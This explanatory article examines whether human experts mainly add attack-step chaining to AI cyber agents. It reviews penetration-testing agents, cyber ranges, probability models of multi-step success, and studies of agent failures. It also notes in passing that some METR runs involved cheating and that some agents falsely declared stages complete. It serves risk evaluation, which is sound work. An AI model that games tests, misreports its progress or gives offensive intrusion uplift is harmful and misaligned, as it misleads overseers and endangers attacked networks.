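# Is chaining the steps of a long attack what human experts add to AI cyber agents?

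## What is the chaining argument, and what does it assume?

An AI cyber agent is a language model that runs tools and commands in a loop to do a security task, such as breaking into a computer network. Security firms build these agents to find weaknesses before criminals do. Criminals and state-backed hackers also use language models, so AI developers and governments test how much new models could help an attacker. According to the chaining argument, models can already perform the separate steps of an attack but fail to link them into a long operation, so a skilled person who linked them could achieve far more with a model than it achieves alone in tests.

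### Intrusions, agents and tests

Penetration testing is legal network intrusion, in which a client hires professionals to break in and report how they did it. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into five phases. The testers gather information about the target (reconnaissance) and find out which machines and services respond (scanning). They then judge which of these have a weakness (vulnerability assessment) and use one to get in (exploitation). Everything they do after getting in is post-exploitation. In a company network, that can mean searching for passwords, using them to reach other machines (lateral movement) and finally copying out the data (exfiltration).

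A step is one bounded part of an attack, such as scanning a network or debugging attack code. Chaining means choosing and ordering the steps so that each one uses the result of the one before, and recovering when one fails. A stolen password, for instance, is useless until the intruder works out which machine accepts it.

An agent does all this by exchanging text with a computer. The model reads its goal and the record of the run so far, then writes a command. The software around the model, called the scaffold, executes the command and adds the output to the record, and the cycle repeats. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal, gives up or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). The text a model can take in at once, its context, is limited, so on long runs the scaffold may condense the older parts of the record.

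The simpler test for such an agent is a capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, describe it as a task in which the model must get into a server and find a hidden string, the "flag". A cyber range is a whole simulated network. In a multi-hop range, as *RangeFactory* (2026) uses the term, the attacker has to use machines it has already taken over to reach other parts of the network. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, is a range that recurs in this research. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it has 32 steps, which evaluators group into 9 milestones, and runs have budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, said the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began to build its own ranges because the public CTFs it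 had been adapting were too simple and represented a defender's monitoring poorly.

On either test, the agent can run autonomously, with a goal and no human help, or in expert-steered mode, where a skilled person plans the attack, redirects the agent or corrects it along the way. The result of an autonomous run is the agent's autonomous score. There is no sharp border between the two modes. In *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, Happe and Cito (2025) describe practices ranging from asking a chatbot for information to overseeing a system that does most of the work. They point out that the interactive and autonomous approaches converge once the person's request is simply to hack a given system.

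### The five premises

Irregular, a company whose security tests leading AI developers use, has put the core of the argument most clearly. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that may do well at reconnaissance, exploitation and gaining higher privileges as separate tasks, yet "completely fail when required to chain them" under realistic time pressure and with limited information. It takes more than this to arrive at a warning about expert attackers. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

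1. Models carry out the single steps of an attack reliably.
2. When models fail at a whole attack, they fail mainly at chaining.
3. Experts can supply the chaining cheaply.
4. An expert and a model together therefore do far better than the model's autonomous score.
5. The pair also does far better than the expert alone.

The claims about the model and the expert suggest the claims about the pair but don't prove them. Researchers can test the claims about the pair directly, and each of the five claims can be wrong for different reasons.

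The chaining argument assumes that the agent can do the individual steps reliably. An agent that produces a working exploit one time in ten is capable of the step, but an expert who has to check its work and throw away nine attempts may get little from the partnership. The argument also assumes that chaining is the obstacle, which may not be true. If a run stops because one exploit is beyond the model, a better plan helps only if there is another way round. Otherwise the expert has to do that step by hand.

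Even where chaining is the trouble, supplying it may be expensive. Someone who steps into a long run has to read enough of the record to know where the attack stands, and doing that again and again could take as long as working alone. Irregular has at least tried to estimate how hard planning is for people. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a system that rates an attack scenario by its difficulty for humans, usually between 0 and 10. If P is the score for planning and orchestration, and s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps, then

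difficulty = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Because of the logarithm, the score depends mostly on the hardest steps, and planning can add at most two points. In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step operation built from the known methods of the Russian espionage group APT29, planning scores 4.2 and so adds 0.84 to a total of 5.4. If that is about right, an expert working with a model would handle the smaller part of the difficulty and leave the larger part to the model, which partly explains the argument's appeal. But the two-point cap is only Irregular's current best estimate, and each point on the scale stands for a roughly exponential increase in difficulty. The score also covers planning one's own attack, which is a different job from keeping track of what a model has been doing.

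The argument assumes that a human expert and an agent together score higher than the agent alone. This could be false if the agent no longer needs the help, and AISI has found that some models have since completed long simulated attacks unaided.

The comparison with the expert alone is the easiest one to forget. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that on a 32-step range an agent completes 10 steps alone, an expert completes 30 alone, and together they complete 31. The pair's score is about three times the agent's, but the AI has added only one step to what the expert could do alone. Measuring how much more dangerous the expert has become requires measuring uplift, the improvement in a person's results due to AI, compared with the same kind of person without it. That improvement may also be in speed. Irregular observes that experts mostly use models to accelerate their work, while non-experts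 increasingly rely on them for planning and troubleshooting. This fits the idea that experts do their own chaining. But the benefit Irregular expects for experts is higher throughput, which a test that counts completed steps would not measure.

### Where the argument came from

In 2023 a chatbot could suggest commands but not run them, so the first systematic tests needed a person to enter them. Deng and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines, which they had divided into 182 sub-tasks. Certified penetration testers entered each command the model proposed and reported the result. They had instructions not to correct even clear errors, though they could adjust commands written for another version of a tool. The experts therefore hardly steered the model, and the results are closer to an autonomous score than the set-up suggests. GPT-4 finished 95 of the 182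 sub-tasks (52%) and 5 of the 13 machines, but neither of the two hard ones.

Across the three models, the most frequent cause of failure was lost context, with 74 cases. The models forgot what they had found earlier, focused on the latest task and neglected other ways in. The chaining argument grew from this observation, but the other failures fit it less well. Deng and colleagues also counted 55 cases of wrong commands, 40 of misread scan results, 37 of misread source code and 34 in which the model could not produce a working exploit. These add up to 166 errors within steps, against 119 for lost context and deadlocks together. For GPT-4 alone, the figures are 47 and 28. The 52% understates how well GPT-4 handled steps, since a model that stalls early never reaches the later sub-tasks, but the models of 2023 still did not do the steps reliably.

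Deng and colleagues then built PentestGPT to try to fix the memory problem with software. One module keeps the whole test as a tree of tasks, each marked as finished, failed or still to do. After every result, it updates the lowest branches and picks the most promising open task. A second module turns that task into commands in a fresh session, so that the details do not crowd out the plan, and a third condenses the output of the tools. Using GPT-4, PentestGPT solved 6 of the 7 easy machines and 2 of the 4 medium ones, while GPT-4 alone had solved 4 and 1. It also completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone. Without the planning module, it completed only 53.6% of the sub-tasks that the full version did, fewer than GPT-4 alone.

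One machine, for example, had two weaknesses that were useful only in combination. GPT-4 found the first but never connected it to the second, while PentestGPT moved back and forth between the two and combined them. On the hard machines, though, PentestGPT brought no notable improvement. Deng and colleagues attribute this to their design, which does not add to what the model knows about vulnerabilities. Better chaining helped only until the individual steps became too difficult. A scaffold did much of this chaining, although Deng and colleagues still called a human in the loop "vital" and let the user revise the task tree by hand. Their results do not show how much an expert would add to the software. PentestGPT has since become autonomous. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) ran the old and new generations on the same three targets, but the set-ups differ in model, framework and memory as well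 as autonomy, so it is impossible to tell from the comparison which change mattered.

The other work that later authors cite for the argument is Happe and Cito's survey of the field's first two years. *PentestChain* (Patel and Almaiah, 2026) summarises the survey as finding that models are strong at retrieving information and interpreting output but weak at long-horizon planning and at generating reliable commands. But Happe and Cito themselves conclude that models are capable of breaking into systems but unreliable. The same agent, run several times against the same test network, finds different weaknesses each time. In one of their examples, the researcher Sean Heelan ran a single prompt 100 times on OpenAI's o3 model, and 8 of the runs identified a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel.

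The survey mentions trouble with multi-step attacks only in its account of earlier studies. A 2023 paper by Happe and colleagues reported that models struggled with complex multi-step attacks and that high-level guidance was important to their performance. In a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, a hierarchical planning system improved results by a factor of 6. Both findings fit the chaining argument, although the planner in the 2024 study was again software. Happe and Cito's explanation of why models do so well fits it less. They argue that penetration testing is largely pattern recognition, because corporate networks resemble one another, and that testers also choose a strategy by matching a network to ones they have seen before. If so, planning is not an obvious weakness for a language model.

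An agent that cannot plan needs a planner, while one that is merely unreliable may need only more attempts or someone to check its output. Happe and Cito warn, however, that repeated attempts take time, cost money and may alert the defender.

Evaluators nevertheless settled on planning as the main problem during 2025. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) reported that models fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of the same thing. In the first edition of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory found that no model could complete an attack from end to end. A few got into the first machine, and the laboratory concluded that AI could handle tactical tasks but not the strategic reasoning needed to attack a layered network. In the February 2026 edition, Liu and colleagues described agents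 that tended to solve a CTF at the first try or not at all, because they failed to debug or change course after an error. The same agents also failed at complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), a hard step that has little to do with chaining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also attributed the limits of autonomous attacks to long sequences, citing agents that lost track of where an attack stood and could not recover from simple errors without a person. Readers of these reports could easily infer that occasional help from an expert might carry an agent very far.

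### What follows if the argument holds

If all five premises are true, an autonomous test understates what a skilled attacker could do with the model, and a developer or government that relies on the score will underestimate the risk. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, similarly argue that most audits fail to account for the freedom that real adversaries have. They were referring to attackers who keep improving their agents, but attackers can also use that freedom to steer an agent by hand. Some tests meant to measure uplift have the same gap. Liu and colleagues separate the risk that AI strengthens a human attacker from the risk that it attacks by itself, and estimate the first by having agents attempt CTF challenges in a sandbox. This measures how well the model performs the steps, so they have to infer how much a person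 would gain from using it.

The chaining argument also implies that a model that can do the steps but cannot link them mostly benefits people who are already skilled. Irregular writes that tests of isolated tasks conceal failures of integration and "therefore underestimate operational risk". Concealing a model's failures would by itself make the model seem more dangerous than it is, but the conclusion follows if someone else can make up for those failures, which a novice usually cannot do. Irregular's benchmark concentrates on low-skilled users, who need the model to link the steps for them.

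Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) relayed findings from early users who had tried Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest cyber-capable models in real environments. They thought the models might still need significant human expertise to work effectively. This is at most partial support for the chaining argument, because the expertise Axios described included validating the models' output as well as directing them, and weeding out false results is not chaining.

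## Why can an agent do each step and still fail the whole attack?

An agent that rarely fails at any one step can still fail at most long attacks, because a long attack gives it so many chances to fail. Suppose that an attack has n steps and the agent has to complete all of them. Each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened at the steps before it. Then

chance of completing the attack = pⁿ

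If an agent got each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones right 90% of the time, it would finish about 3% of its attacks. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%. The two agents would look similar on a test of single steps, but the weaker one would nearly always fail the whole attack. An evaluator might conclude that it cannot plan, although the difference in this calculation comes only from its lower success rate on each step.

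### What an expert adds

Now suppose that an expert watches the run and rescues a failed step with probability r, by redirecting the agent or by doing the step by hand. Each step then succeeds with probability

p′ = p + (1 − p)r

If r is 0.8, the expert raises the 90% agent's success rate per step to 98%, and its chance of finishing the attack rises from 3% to about 52%, which is 15 times as high. The same expert raises the 99% agent's success rate per step to 99.8%, and its chance of finishing rises from 72% to about 94%, which is only 1.3 times as high.

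| Agent's success per step | Whole attack, agent alone | Whole attack, with the expert | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 340 |
| 90% | 3% | 52% | 15 |
| 95% | 19% | 72% | 3.7 |
| 99% | 72% | 94% | 1.3 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 99% | 1.03 |

The expert multiplies the chance of success by (1 + r(1 − p)/p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as p, the agent's success rate on each step, approaches 1. So an expert and a model together can do far better than the model alone in one generation of models but not in the next. When p is low, the multiple is huge but means little, because the attack still usually fails. If the agent gets half its steps right, the expert raises the chance of success from about one in four billion to 3%.

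How much the expert multiplies the score also depends on what evaluators count. On average, the 90% agent completes about 9 of the 32 steps before its first failure, and about 23 with the expert's help. The expert therefore multiplies the number of steps completed by less than 3, but the number of attacks completed by 15. Evaluators can also measure the length of attack that succeeds half the time. An expert who rescues 80% of failures leaves only a fifth of them, so this length grows about fivefold, from 7 steps to 34 for the 90% agent and from 69 to about 346 for the 99% agent. This factor hardly changes as the model improves. Better models reduce the expert's advantage on a given network, but the advantage returns if attackers attempt longer operations.

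A rescue rate of 0.8 is hard to achieve because the expert has to notice a failure before fixing it. If the expert notices only half of the failures and fixes 80% of those, the rescue rate drops to 0.4 and the chance of completing the whole attack falls from 52% to 14%.

### Where the formula breaks down

The steps of a real attack differ in difficulty. Suppose one of the 32 steps is an exploit that the agent manages 5% of the time and the expert cannot do. Even with perfect help on the other 31 steps, the whole attack would succeed at most 5% of the time. If the agent is 90% reliable on those 31 steps and the expert rescues 80% of its failures there, the success rate rises 14-fold, from 0.2% to 2.7%, but the attack still almost always fails.

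Agents can also retry failed steps, but failures tend to repeat. If a second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, one retry at every step would raise the 90% agent's success rate per step to 99%, slightly above the expert's. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, runs each agent on the same task several times. If the runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would either all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% did. Zhao (2026) discusses this figure in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a study of how failures build up within a task. Another attempt helps little when the cause of the failure remains, but an expert may know something the agent doesn't.

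Correlation between the steps of one attack, by contrast, reduces the expert's value. Suppose the agent's 90% success rate per step is an average over two equally common kinds of network, one where it never fails a step and one where it succeeds at 80% of them. The agent then finishes about 50% of its attacks instead of 3%. The expert raises this to about 64%, which is only 1.3 times as many.

Retrying also requires the agent to notice that something went wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs on software, terminal and science tasks in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. Agents still solved the task after that mistake in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed it. Agents fixing software recovered 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed their errors, while agents working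 in a terminal recovered 19% of the time. An attacking agent probably gets clear feedback on some mistakes and none on others. It sees at once that a login has failed, but gets no signal that it has misjudged which machine matters.

A network may also offer more than one way in. If an attacker has two independent 32-step routes, each with a 3% chance of success, having both only raises the chance to about 7%. Having two independent ways to do every step raises it to 72%. Alternatives help most when they are available all along the route and the agent switches to them when needed.

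Some mistakes end the attack because they alert a defender, and Happe and Cito warned that repeated attempts can raise such an alert. If one failed step in ten shut the agent out for good, the 52% would fall to 40%, and an expert who rescued all the remaining failures would reach only 72%. An expert who steps in after the alarm is too late, so in a monitored network, stopping a bad command is more useful than repairing its effects.

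### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The formula treats every step as equally risky. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar rule for time, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. He used METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, which METR had also timed people on. Under this rule, an agent's success rate declines exponentially with the length of the task. METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task in human working time that an agent completes half the time, is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

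If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon, the longest task it completes 80% of the time, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His curve fitted about as well as METR's with one parameter fewer, though he compared them by eye and called for a formal test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR study he drew on, put the 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% ones, rather than about a third, so even the early data departed somewhat from a constant rate.

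Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. One explanation is that people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, and the chaining argument depends on experts having this ability. But Ord noted that a group of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern even if none of them corrected any mistakes.

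In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a newer fit to METR's data in which the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. The fit has a shape parameter, k, which is 1 for a constant rate and below 1 for a falling one. Every model had a k below 1, mostly near 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. Newer models failed less often on tasks of every length, but k barely changed.

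Zhao showed in November 2026 that such a curve cannot show whether the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. If METR tested it on equal numbers of both, it would complete 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate would predict 25% for the two-hour tasks. The failure rate would appear to fall with task length even though it is constant within every task. Zhao therefore analyzed repeated runs of the same tasks. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, these runs suggested that the failure rate rises as a task goes on. In the newer data, nine of ten strong models gave the same result in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated.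 Even a clear result could just mean that long tasks are harder per minute.

So pⁿ is a useful calculation, but no one has established it as a law for agents. An expert should give most of their help early if the failure rate falls during an attack, but has to stay until the end if it rises.

### Failing with the plan in hand

METR's tasks mix planning with carrying out the plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution alone in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a number between −99 and 99. At each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), any failure was one of execution.

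The experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, so the simple formula, which requires constant accuracy, does not apply.

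The longer text or the models' own earlier mistakes might have been confusing them. To find out, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the conversation to include a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no wrong answers in the record, accuracy was lower than at the start, but this loss was smaller in larger models and nearly vanished in the largest. With more wrong answers in the record, accuracy fell further, in larger models too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors most likely continues with more of them.

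An expert could have helped by correcting the record of earlier answers, but not by supplying a better plan, because the models already had a perfect one. Deleting the earlier history also helped, and that needs no expertise. The effect of earlier wrong answers disappeared in models trained to reason before answering. Qwen3's reasoning versions were as accurate at turn 100 with a record full of wrong answers as with a correct one.

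Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions leading models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 additions. If the steps of an attack were that easy, GPT-5 would complete all 32 steps more than 99% of the time. Length alone therefore no longer explains why a model of that class would fail in a network. Either the steps are hard or the model chooses the wrong ones. The experiment does not show which, because it allowed only one correct plan and did not credit a model for correcting itself.

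Other controlled tests suggest that models also choose steps badly. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) used environments with fixed, predictable rules and left the planning to the models. Models that picked whatever looked best at each step left the correct path early and rarely returned to it. When models compared whole courses of action before choosing, they stayed on the correct path much longer and could recover from an early error.

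### How long runs go wrong

In actual intrusion attempts, agents lose track of facts. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) read the records of 200 failed runs by five penetration-testing systems. In 18% of them, the main problem was forgotten context, such as when an agent found a password early on but no longer had it when it needed to log in. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes an agent that lost track of which machine it was on and searched its own computer for the flag. It also repeated stages it had finished, and as the task grew longer, it began to doubt flags it had already found.

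An agent that ignores a fact behaves like one that has forgotten it, so it is easy to blame failures on forgetting. *Big Enough to Break Out* tested whether forgetting was the cause by giving agents a record of everything they had already explored. The record did not improve results, although on the three short targets the newer system had forgotten nothing that the record could restore. In all three stalled runs of the older system that the researchers reviewed, the agent kept trying one failing approach even though its record already contained findings that pointed to other approaches. One of those runs also included real forgetting, but that was not what finally stopped it.

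Deng and colleagues attribute 16% of the failures to such premature commitment and 12% to its opposite, reconnaissance that never leads to an attack. *Big Enough to Break Out* found the second pattern in three runs by Claude Opus 5 on a longer target. Each run had 56 to 59 tasks, nearly all of them surveys and tests, and none gained a foothold. The agent kept dividing the same two services into ever finer questions, without repeating old work. Deng and colleagues found that in another 12% of failures, agents completed separate stages but did not connect them. They trace all these problems to agents' inability to tell whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30, which human testers judge from experience. If they are right, an expert could contribute a good deal just by telling the agent whether to abandon a path or continue.

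The same pattern appears outside hacking. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro in test environments where an agent has to discover the rules. In 38 of them the agent settled too early on a poor strategy, in 27 it failed to use evidence it had collected, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions. Many runs had more than one of these faults.

Some agents in *Staying on the Attack Path* also stopped too soon, declaring a stage complete when they had only worked out how to do it. Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself, so an expert who checks only the end of a run will miss most failures. Other AI models are not yet much help, since the best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tried as judges found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs.

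One error often leads to more. In the same data, a step in a terminal task was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one. For software tasks, the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%. Some of this gap may exist only because hard steps come in clusters, since these errors occurred naturally, whereas Sinha and colleagues inserted theirs. But the share of errors that did not result from earlier ones also fell, from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. If most late errors result from earlier ones, an expert who catches the first error prevents several others, and the rescue formula underestimates the value of early help.

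But early help requires early detection. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, none of them doing security work. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, long before the visible failure. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also does not undo what it has done to other machines or cancel an alarm it has set off.

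### What later models changed

Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes as well as at carrying out individual steps. Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that newer models adapted to their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had tended to repeat actions that failed. The newer models still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information, and both problems are usually present in an unfamiliar network.

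Time horizons then grew so much that METR's tasks became too short to measure them. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the later version take people 16 hours or more. In June, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if runs with cheating counted as failures, and about 71 hours if they were left out. METR considered neither estimate reliable, but even the lower one is more than ten times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes. Together with the unaided attacks AISI has recorded, this increase suggests that the strongest models have moved down the table, towards the rows where an expert can add little.

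Agents still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which has models write code for working 3D worlds, found that scores fell as the number of connected stages grew. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it did on short tasks, and so did Claude Fable 5.1 when it ran in Anthropic's coding tool. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's tool, Codex CLI, so part of the drop came from the software around the model.

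## Do tests show that models fail at chaining and not at the steps?

The chaining argument depends on two claims: models carry out single steps reliably, and when they fail at a whole attack, it is mainly because they chain the steps poorly. The second claim is hard to test because a failed attack shows where the agent stopped but not why.

### Why a stalled run is hard to diagnose

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on AISI's cyber ranges and on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for cyber work even when it came out. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks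 and kept pace with it on the range as far as step 11, where GLM-5.2 stalled.

AISI warns that its range results do not show why a model stalled in a long attack. The model may have lacked the cyber skill for one particular step, or it may have been unable to keep planning and executing for so long. Even when two models do equally well on the narrow tasks, a missing skill could explain why one gets much further. Those tasks cover skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering, and a model could match Opus 4.6 on all of them and still lack whatever the next step of the range required. AISI also treats its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow tasks, because it has only a few ranges.

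The record of a run does not always show whether an agent failed at a step or at chaining. In one stalled run in *Big Enough to Break Out*, the agent extracted the clue it needed, mistook what the clue referred to, and followed the wrong interpretation for the rest of the run. The researchers blamed both a misread result, which is a failure within a step, and a failure to see the way forward, which is closer to chaining. In *Staying on the Attack Path*, an agent's attack worked and the flag appeared in the middle of a long output, but the agent left it out of its summary, so the flag did not reach the next stage.

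Evaluators also have to decide how big a step is. Irregular calls its single-skill tests "atomic", but the hardest of them require a model to chain several vulnerabilities, according to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. A model that fails such a test counts as failing a step, even if it could exploit each vulnerability separately.

A better test is to change one thing about the agent and see which failures disappear. Deng and colleagues did this in 2026, after sorting the 200 failed runs they had read into two groups. In 42% of the runs, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or some knowledge, or used a tool wrongly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but planned badly or lost track of the attack. The split depended on the length of the attack. On web challenges of one to three steps, 68% of failures came from missing tools or knowledge. On a simulated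 company network where an attack takes five to ten linked steps, 79% came from planning or losing track.

Deng and colleagues then tried a fix for each problem. When they gave the original PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, it completed 38% of the web challenges, up from 27%. When they added a mechanism that estimates the difficulty of each line of attack, planning failures fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate of tool and knowledge failures stayed the same.

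That is good evidence that chaining was the main obstacle on longer attacks for the agents of 2025. An important weakness is that Deng and colleagues judged that an agent had the necessary skills if it had used its tools successfully earlier in the run. But an agent can use a tool well on one machine and still be unable to break into a harder one. If it then kept trying, or went looking for an easier target, its record would look like bad planning.

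### From one flaw to several

The CTF results of Liu and colleagues only partly support the chaining argument, because their agents failed at reverse engineering as well as at planning. A second test in the same report compares single flaws with chained ones more directly. Liu and colleagues gave agents 32 challenges based on publicly known software flaws. Seventeen had one flaw on one machine. Seven had several machines, sometimes including harmless ones. In five, the agent had to take over one machine to reach the next, and in three, a firewall protected the target. Each model had five attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once.

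The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 59% on challenges with a single flaw, 37% on those with several machines and 13% on chained challenges. There were only five chained challenges, so completing one would have scored 20%, and the 13% must be partial credit. The hardest chain had three flaws spread over two connected networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got into the first machine, but neither managed to reach the second network from it. Liu and colleagues blamed a lack of strategic reasoning, as the laboratory had in the first edition.

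The details give some support for this, since models exploited at least one of the three flaws fairly often on its own. But the best model failed on 41% of the single flaws, even with five attempts at each. If its chances on each flaw were independent, it would exploit three flaws of that difficulty in a row only about a fifth of the time, even with no trouble chaining them. Nearly every model also failed on two of the common types of flaw, with or without detailed guidance. Because the agents in this test did not do the steps reliably, we can learn little from their failure on the chains about what would happen if they did.

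The challenges with several machines are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47% on single flaws and 16% on these challenges. It could reach every machine directly, so it did not need a long sequence of break-ins. According to Liu and colleagues, agents scanned the network inefficiently, failed to tell vulnerable services from secure ones, and got stuck investigating harmless machines. Choosing what to attack is part of chaining, and an expert could plausibly help by pointing out the right machine. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of challenges are small and not matched flaw for flaw.

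The firewall results are unusable because Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any firewall, but their table of scores lists one success each for three models.

### Giving agents an expert's plan

The closest thing to a direct test is to give models the same attack with and without an expert's plan. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) did this in *Autonomous Adversary*, for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They built an isolated copy of a company's Windows network. The agent starts with a foothold on one machine, has to reach a protected file on another, and then has to remove its traces. The first attack has nine tasks and one move to a more privileged account and machine. The second has ten tasks and several such moves, and a password recovered at one stage makes a later stage possible.

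Each attack could run in three modes. In the autonomous mode, the model received only the objective and what it could see from its foothold. In the self-scaffolded mode, it first wrote its own list of tasks and decided what counted as completing each one. In the expert-defined mode, a person supplied a fixed list of tasks in the right order, with a way to check each result. Nobody helped during the run in any mode, so the experiment measures the value of a good plan but not the value of an expert who stays to correct mistakes. The numbers below show how many of the listed tasks the model completed in the best of several runs.

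| Model | First attack, autonomous | First attack, own list | First attack, expert's plan | Second attack, autonomous | Second attack, own list | Second attack, expert's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16/20 | 10/20 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 4/20 | 6/10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5/20 | 19/20 | 9/9 | 7/20 | 8/20 | 6/10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2/10 | 6/13 | 9/9 | 3/16 | 2/15 | 5/10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4/11 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 3/11 | 2/11 | 4/10 |
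| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | – | 2/10 | 1/9 | – | – | – |

On the first attack, three of the five models completed every task with the expert's plan. With the plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 17 minutes and 129,000 tokens. Working autonomously, it used 199 minutes and 1.25 million tokens and never reached the file. The three models could evidently do all the steps, though one task took four attempts and a task in another run took nine. For these models, the results on this attack support the chaining argument well.

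It holds up less well on the second attack, which no model finished. Even with the expert's plan, the models completed only 40% to 60% of the tasks, so a missing plan cannot be the reason. Mamun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is often reliably executing steps that depend on one another and checking that they worked, rather than forming a plan.

The agents had three recurring problems. They failed to get or keep control of the intended machine, they guessed passwords or assumed they had them instead of obtaining them from the network, and they mistook partial results for success. On the first attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from its own list, spent 29 minutes and 133,000 tokens on a failed search for login details. It then carried on as if the search had worked, tried an old password that was not valid on the new machine, and never reached its objective.

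Losing control of a machine is a failure within a step, while acting on a password the model never obtained is a failure to link steps, which can happen however good the plan is. The second attack therefore counts against the idea that models only need to be told what to do and in what order. It counts less against the broader claim about chaining, which includes noticing and recovering from failures. An expert's plan alone was not enough here. An expert who stayed to check each result might have achieved more, but Mamun and colleagues did not test that.

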